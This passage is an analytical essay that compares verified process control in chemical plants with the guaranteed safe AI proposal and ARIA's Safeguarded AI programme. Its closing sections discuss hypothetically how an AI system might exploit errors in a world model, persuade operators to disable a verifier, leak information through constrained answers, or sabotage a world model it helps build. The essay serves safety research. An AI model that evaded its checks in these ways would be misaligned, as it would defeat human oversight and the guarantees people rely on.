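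One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose specification consists of many rules ranked by priority. The ranked constraints in some of Adersa's controllers are closer to this than a weighted sum of penalties is.

### Proofs and commissioning tests

The two kinds of MPC differ most on the verifier scale. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and level 2 is a standard set of tests that outsiders can audit and use to compare systems. At levels 3 to 7, the verifier searches for failures more and more systematically. At level 8, it also has a formula for how much of the state space a finite search has left uncovered. At level 9, it produces an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, and a formal proof puts that bound at zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level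 8 or above.

A robust MPC proof reaches level 9. For the made-up reactor with its tube controller, the probability of ever passing the limit is zero from any start up to 1.8, if the model and the disturbance bound are correct. The proof falls short of level 10, even though the general argument is short, because for a real plant it also relies on an error set and a terminal set that may consist of thousands of numbers, and only a program can check those. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for a formal proof. People then need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

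Controllers whose guarantees hold with probability $1-\delta$ also reach level 9 if their proofs are valid and their statistical assumptions hold, because $\delta$ is then an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Commercial controllers are near the bottom of the scale. Engineers choose the scenarios for simulation and commissioning tests largely from experience, which is level 1, or perhaps level 2 if a company runs the same tests on every project. These tests may be good enough for the purpose, but nobody can calculate from them how often an output will go beyond its limit.

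The hard limits on inputs are an exception. Keeping a fuel setpoint below its maximum needs no model of the furnace, so the guarantee technically belongs at world-model level 5, which is for specifications that hold in every possible world. A line of code that clips the setpoint would also be easy to verify at level 9. But a furnace can overheat with all its setpoints in range. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only a system's outputs, but the consequences of those outputs are often what matters. High levels on the world-model and verification scales are worth little if the specification covers something unimportant.

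The table gives the placements for limits on outputs.

| Component | Robust MPC as proved in papers | MPC as sold and run |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Depends on the plant model that somebody supplies | 1 for a neural network, close to 3 for a small, well-audited linear model |
| Specification | 3 | 3, but mostly as a preference |
| Verifier | 9, arguably 10 | 1 or 2 |

### Acceptable risk, numbers and coverage

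The definition also requires the specification to encode society's view of acceptable risk, the guarantee to be quantitative, and the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification.

Operating limits mostly fail the criterion about acceptable risk. A refinery may set a temperature limit to protect its product, and a robust proof takes that limit as given, whatever the reason for it. Trip limits do better, because engineers decide how reliable a trip must be based on how often an accident would be tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Ideally, though, they want the figure to be set by collective deliberation, and a company's internal risk target falls short of that.

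The paper's appendix gives a precise test for the quantitative guarantee. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$. The verifier calculates or estimates a range for $\psi(\pi,m)$, and the system qualifies if that range lies within a permitted set.

For the made-up reactor, let $\psi$ be the probability that the temperature stays within 4 forever under the worst disturbance the model allows. With a robust controller and a start at 1.8 or below, $\psi$ is exactly 1. With a start at 1.9, it is 0, because the model allows a constant disturbance of 0.1, which would take the temperature past the limit in eight steps even under full cooling. Nobody has calculated $\psi$ for a commercial controller with soft limits, so the only defensible range for it is 0 to 1.

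Whether a model covers every relevant effect depends partly on the specification. For a temperature limit, the model has to include everything that can heat or cool the reactor, such as side reactions and stuck valves. Chemists and instrument engineers know how to work through that long list. If the specification were that nobody near the plant comes to harm, the model would also have to include the relief valves, the flare, the wind and the traffic. A controller's model of a distillation tower would not have included the pickup truck that probably ignited the vapour at Texas City.

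Meeting the criterion for acceptable risk makes the criterion for coverage harder to meet. Engineers can model nearly everything that affects one temperature, but society cares about that temperature only because of what might happen if it goes over its limit. A specification closer to what society cares about needs a much larger model. Robust MPC seems to do well on coverage partly because its specifications are so narrow, and even then its proofs assume coverage rather than prove it.

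Judged strictly, a robust MPC proof meets the criterion for a quantitative guarantee, and it could meet the other two with a suitable limit and a model that covered the plant. Commercial MPC on its own meets none of the three for its output limits.

### The plant as a whole

That comparison may be unfair to commercial practice, because Dalrymple and colleagues apply their definition to an AI together with the hardware and software around it. The equivalent in a refinery is the whole unit, including its trips and relief valves. Engineers do have a figure for accidents, not just temperatures, across the whole unit, such as the one accident in 100,000 years in the earlier example.

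However, they get this number by multiplying failure rates for the scenarios that somebody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a closely related method, fault trees, which they describe as a kind of deduction in probabilistic logic. They include it in their section on empirical assessment, as a way to get stronger bounds than testing alone. For more dangerous AI systems, they expect a model-based approach to be necessary. A refinery's best numerical safety claim therefore resembles the kind of evidence that guaranteed safe AI is supposed to improve on.

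The layers around a plant controller match part of the proposal better. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed AI for signs that its world model is wrong, and disabling it if they appear. They also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, because simply switching it off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car in traffic. Refineries have such a backup in their safety instrumented systems, but they mostly lack the monitor, because bias correction treats a wrong prediction as another disturbance rather than as a sign that the model is wrong.

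The paper also suggests approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. An MPC controller works in much the same way if, at every cycle, it falls back on its last checked plan unless a new plan passes the check.

### What the proposal takes from control engineering

Dalrymple and colleagues do not mention MPC or process control by name in their main text. They remark that writing safety specifications is routine in controller design, citing a 2009 book by Tabuada on hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with discrete logic. Their examples of hand-written world models for controllers come from aircraft and self-driving cars. Their chart of verification methods includes a label for optimal control, the wider field that MPC belongs to.

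"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" comes closest to describing MPC in its survey of related work. It notes that an automated planner can be a "self-verifying" AI system, because it generates plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. That would be a fair description of MPC with hard limits, but the passage is about planning programs from AI research. Classical planners handle only true-or-false variables and a world without uncertainty, though later versions allow for chance. The paper doesn't claim to have invented the three-part architecture, and suggests that the first system with separate parts for modelling, specification and verification was the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon published in 1961.

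The paper refers to the process industries indirectly, in a footnote. The footnote compares Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which classify models by how dangerous their capabilities are, to the safety integrity levels in standards such as IEC 61508. IEC 61508 is the general standard behind IEC 61511, which chemical plants use to grade their trips. The paper therefore cites the grading of simple safety devices in plants, not the optimising controller.

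### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple has also tried to put the proposal into practice through the Safeguarded AI programme, which he launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme now has £59 million. An early description by ARIA gave nuclear power and passenger aviation as the programme's models for quantitative safety guarantees. The description did not mention process control, although nuclear plants and refineries have similar safety systems.

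The programme's machine-learning work originally aimed for sound bounds on the probability of failure, which is level 9, the same as a robust MPC proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened the target to levels 7 to 9 because the earlier target excluded some approaches ARIA wanted to explore. The work could then also include estimates that are certain to become correct only in the limit, provided that they use adversarial training (training on cases chosen to make the system fail). At level 7, the search is certain to cover every case only if it runs for ever, which falls short of the level 8 that Dalrymple and colleagues consider necessary for strong guarantees.

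The plan included controlling physical equipment. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) asked for decision-support tools or "safeguarded autonomous AI control systems". It wanted to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI would have no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, listed energy systems, infectious disease, climate and weather, aircraft and spaceflight, and robots working near people among the applications under consideration, but did not mention chemical plants.

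In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that its toolkit would expand beyond "cyber-physical system control" (software that controls physical equipment) to include areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning because Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications but let the existing projects finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

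Dalrymple's reasons for the change were that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The change isn't evidence against verified control of industrial equipment, since none of this suggests that anyone had tried it and failed. But ARIA moved away from these applications before they could provide much evidence that it works.

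Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as programme director. An appendix to her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, lists "industrial process control" and the tuning of bioreactors as possible applications but doesn't discuss them further. Ammann does describe a suitable architecture, in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller share a safety certificate. This closely resembles the backup switching that control engineers already use to supervise learned controllers. She also recommends using Lyapunov functions and their learned variants as certificates, because checking one is far easier than finding it. The programme has therefore borrowed a good deal from control theory, but the thesis doesn't mention MPC or its record in refineries.

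Most of the funded research is more abstract. The project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site has 22 theory projects, many in category theory and probability, and none has process control in its title. The application ARIA features most prominently concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is working with companies to test its tools. This work is close to the chemical industry, but it deals with delivering drugs, not running the reactors that make them.

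The newer call for proposals, ARIA (2026), is about cybersecurity and cites HACMS as its precedent. HACMS was a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The hardened systems withstood intense attacks by expert testers. This is a stronger practical precedent than most of the robust MPC papers, because the software ran on real machines. But resisting hackers is a different property from keeping a temperature or an altitude within limits.

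As of October 2026, ARIA has published no account of a verified controller running in an industrial plant, though one of the early application teams may have done some work towards one. According to the funding page on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site, ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and expects to support only a few projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for a trial on a working plant even if somebody proposes one.

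## Does the precedent carry over to general AI systems?

If chemical plants are a precedent for guaranteed safe AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Plants are complex and dangerous.
2. Guarantees based on a model of the plant keep it within its limits.
3. Engineers can give a general AI system the same kind of model, specification and check.
4. Verified control of AI is therefore an extension of engineering that already works.

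This argument is a reconstruction. Dalrymple and colleagues think that general AI systems can have a world model, a specification and a verifier, though they call all three difficult to build. But their historical example is bridges, not chemical plants. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theory of civil engineering cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. That is good evidence that theory can make dangerous things safer, although better materials and inspection probably helped too.

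### Plants without proofs

Chemical plants are dangerous, but they are complex in a manageable way. Even the olefins controller's hundreds of inputs and outputs were all numbers with known meanings, and the list stayed the same from day to day. Engineers had also chosen the vessels, pipes and valves so that the plant would behave predictably.

Commercial controllers mostly ran without guarantees that their outputs would stay within limits, and the plants' numerical safety claims rest on separate devices. The claim that guarantees keep plants within their limits is therefore mostly false historically, and proofs can explain very little of refineries' safety record.

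This doesn't count against the proofs themselves. We could still make the weaker, true claim that control engineers can prove a controller will keep a modelled plant within its limits. But that would support only a weaker conclusion, that verified control of AI would extend a body of theorems and simulations rather than decades of industrial practice.

### No agreed state and no list of harms

The theorems about model predictive control start from a state, such as the reactor's temperature, and a limit on it. For an AI system that gives financial advice, nobody has agreed what the state is. It would have to include the user's savings and debts, as well as things no instrument measures, such as what the user will do with the advice and how markets will react if the system gives a million other people the same advice.

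The specification is no easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as AI systems become more general.

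Chemical plants also respond slowly, which gives the controller time to correct its mistakes. The effects of a bad move on the furnace showed up in the measurements within minutes. A software agent may take hundreds of actions in that time, and the harm from one of them, such as a security hole in code it wrote, may not appear for months, too late for feedback to correct much of it.

Unlike a furnace, people also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a good test record can stop being valid because, for example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The same change would just as easily invalidate a world model fitted to the drivers' earlier behaviour.

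In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather developers list the threats that worry them and examine each one directly. He isn't against formal verification, and he maintains a widely used tool for testing whether programs have the properties they should.

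Moving the problem from the AI to the model can be progress if the model is easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, an engineer can test a model of a furnace without understanding the neural network that proposes the fuel pressures. Human behaviour lacks this advantage, because a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

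Research on learned world models suggests that better prediction won't close this gap by itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to infer safety. A model may retain all the information its task requires and still lose information that safety requires. For example, two situations may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe.

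Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case must also show how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Step tests give engineers this causal knowledge about a furnace, but nobody can run a comparable test on an economy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

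### Keeping to narrow tasks

Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything an AI system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues say safety can often be defined for a specific task, and list early targets that need no elaborate world model. These include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

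The difficulty of guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser is safe depends heavily on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that these machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He is probably right that it is far out of reach. But a synthesiser could instead compare each order with a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, and refuse all others. The proof would then only have to show that the machine matches strings of letters correctly. Researchers with a new, harmless sequence would have to wait for the board's approval, and the guarantee would be only as good as the board's judgement.

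One option in between is for the machine to reject any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter human cells. This over-approximates the danger from viruses, so it would also block some gene therapies. It would still miss many toxins, which cause harm without a virus.

Narrowing the task makes the proposal much more feasible, but it also removes part of the reason for pursuing it. The case for guaranteed safe AI is strongest for powerful general systems, which are the hardest to model. A verified synthesiser would protect people from some of the things a general AI system might attempt, whoever built that system, but only if every synthesiser had the same safeguard. It would not make the AI itself any safer.

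A narrow tool may also be turned into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds points out that somebody can ask a tool which action would be best, have it express the answer as commands to a robot, and repeat this in a loop. A gate between the commands and the robot would still work, provided the loop's owner can't connect the robot some other way. This is less of a concern in a refinery, where one company owns the controller, the valves and the wires between them.

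Guarantees proved separately may also fail when systems are connected. Suppose two copies of the made-up reactor share a cooling system, and each has a robust controller whose proof assumes one unit of cooling. Both proofs are valid, but the shared system can deliver only 1.5 units. If both reactors are at 1.8 and both meet the worst disturbance, each needs a full unit and neither is guaranteed to get it. Somebody has to verify the two reactors together, and in an economy with hundreds of narrow AI systems, verifiers would have to find a great many such connections.

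### Putting the model's error into the guarantee

A second reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They suggest that the model could list several ways a person might behave and that the verifier could check that the specification holds for each. This keeps the model readable, since nobody has to predict which behaviour will occur.

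A full list of what could happen may be so long that no action can be proved safe. Suppose an AI system recommends doses of a medicine, and its model allows for a patient who takes any amount. No recommendation is then provably safe, so a useful proof has to assume that patients won't swallow the whole bottle. The made-up reactor has the same problem when the disturbance bound exceeds two thirds, because no controller can then guarantee safety.

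*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites research on learned models in which the error between the detailed and simpler versions can be measured. If that approach scales, a proof could include the measured error as a margin, much as a tube controller does. The measurement would still have to cover the situations the agent will meet.

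Uncertainty can also take the form of a probability. If the model's chance of error per step is at most $\epsilon$, the chance of $n$ safe steps is at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. The table gives this lower bound for a year of operation by that controller, by a system that acts once a second, and by a fleet of 1,000 systems that each act once a minute.

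| Chance of model error per step | One system, every minute | One system, every second | 1,000 systems, every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.59 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.9995 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.9999995 | 0.99997 | 0.9995 |

An error rate of one in a million steps guarantees a single slow controller little better than even odds of a safe year. The real odds may be better, because many model errors do no harm. AI systems tend to act faster than plant controllers and to run in many copies at once, so they would need much lower error rates for the same assurance.

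The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step given that no error has happened yet. If it limits only the overall chance at each step, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the guaranteed probability of no error drops to $1-n\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is one in a million, that is 0.47 instead of 0.59. The difference is negligible when $n\epsilon$ is small.

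Showing that $\epsilon$ is small enough is much harder than putting it into the formula. If a model makes no errors in $m$ independent steps under unchanging conditions, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about $3/m$. Establishing a rate below $10^{-6}$ this way takes three million steps, or 5.7 years at one step a minute. A rate below $10^{-9}$ takes three billion steps, or 5,700 years. A thousand copies could collect those steps in 5.7 years, but the bound would hold only if their situations were independent. Engineers can shorten the testing for a reactor because conservation of energy limits how fast it can heat up, but no equally firm law limits what people will do with a chatbot's advice.

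### Every method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint about world models more generally, by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They go further and argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method.

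A developer who relies on testing assumes that users will behave roughly like the testers, and may never write that down. An explicit assumption such as "the disturbance never exceeds 0.1" seems better, because one measurement of 0.2 would refute it. However, a model's assumptions can be checked this way only if people can read them. According to Zou, the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside today's learned world models. A neural network with billions of weights contains a great many assumptions, but none in a form that a regulator could challenge.

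The further claim is too strong, because some methods require fewer assumptions than others. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whether the rise was caused by a stuck valve, a side reaction or a mistake in the controller's code. Its designer has to know how fast the pressure could rise, but doesn't need a model that predicts which of these will happen. Such a safeguard can therefore be well justified even when a proof about the whole system isn't.

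Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that AI systems dangerous enough to matter must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This is a clever reply to the objection that the world is too chaotic. But a system needs to model only one workable harmful plan, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them. The system's knowledge may also be stored in its weights, in a form nobody can yet extract for the verifier to use.

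### An optimiser that finds the model's mistakes

Adversarial pressure is the hardest difference to deal with. A capable AI system may search for conditions in which the model used to guarantee its safety is wrong, either on purpose or as a side effect of optimising. Weather, feedstock and fouling disturb a chemical plant, but not by targeting the errors in its model.

This changes the meaning of $\epsilon$. Suppose the model is wrong about one in a million of the actions that an AI system could propose. If the system chooses its actions without regard to those errors, $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. If it instead examines a million random actions at each step and proposes one that the model gets wrong whenever it finds one, the chance of an error at each step is about 63 per cent, and the chance of getting through five steps without one is below 1 per cent, even though the model is the same. The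 formula remains valid, but $\epsilon$ has to hold for the actions that this system will choose, and tests with ordinary actions can't establish that.

A planner that ranks plans by their predicted results will favour good plans, but also plans whose results the model overestimates, even if the system has no hostile intention. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with published neural-network world models. The planners it tested look for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is as close as possible to a picture of the goal. The usual method tries 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

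In one task, Tian and colleagues tested a planner on 148 problems in which an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. At round 30, the planner no longer solved 64 of the 122 problems that it had solved at some point.

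In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent of them.

Keeping the planner's actions within the range of the training data cut the losses in the door task from 52 to 37 per cent. It made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly. The model's predictions were also nearly useless for telling bad plans from good ones, so a verifier that relied on the same model would have approved many of the failures.

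A different check worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If these didn't match the planned actions, the planner lowered the plan's score. Success in the door task rose to 76 per cent, and planning took at most about 3 per cent longer. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a verifier, but the higher success rate comes with no guarantee.

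Earlier work had made the sampling planner look safer. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a planner that improves its actions by following the slope of the model's predicted cost. On 50 maze problems, the slope-following planner found plans that looked excellent in the model but failed in the simulator, while the sampling planner showed almost no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues also found no losses with the sampling planner on that maze task, but they found the heavy losses on the door task with the same family of world model. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another.

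These experiments measured success rates on simulated tasks, not whether safety limits held. In the main tests the planner also carried out its whole plan without measuring again, which a predictive controller wouldn't do. Fresh measurements probably prevent some of the failures but not all, since the extra check still raised success from 70 to 81 per cent in the cube task with replanning.

Robust control partly protects against an opponent because its guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including one chosen to do the most damage. To defeat the guarantee, an opponent has to find something outside the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. They therefore want verified hardware underneath the verified software.

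A learned controller behind a safety filter has few ways to get outside the bound because it can only send a number for the cooling valve. A general AI system sends text and code, so it could persuade an operator to raise a limit or switch off the verifier. A margin for temperature disturbances, however large, would not protect against this.

Restricting what the system can send is therefore one of the better defences. If a problem has exactly one correct answer, and the verifier requires a proof that the answer is both correct and unique, the system can only give that answer or refuse. Each use lets it send at most one bit of its own choosing. A system used once a minute for a year could still send about 66 kilobytes, or roughly 11,000 words, if somebody is decoding it. Most useful work, such as writing software, also has many acceptable answers.

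The AI system being checked might even help to build the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write parts of the world model and propose specifications, with people auditing the results. This may be the only practical way to model anything large, but it could also let an AI system deliberately leave gaps in the model. Wang and colleagues write that a model's value as an evaluator depends partly on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. A second AI system trained on much the same data may not be independent enough, for the same reason that a second transmitter of the same type would not have helped at Texas City. Independence is easier to achieve in refineries, because their optimising controllers play no part in calculating their own trip limits.
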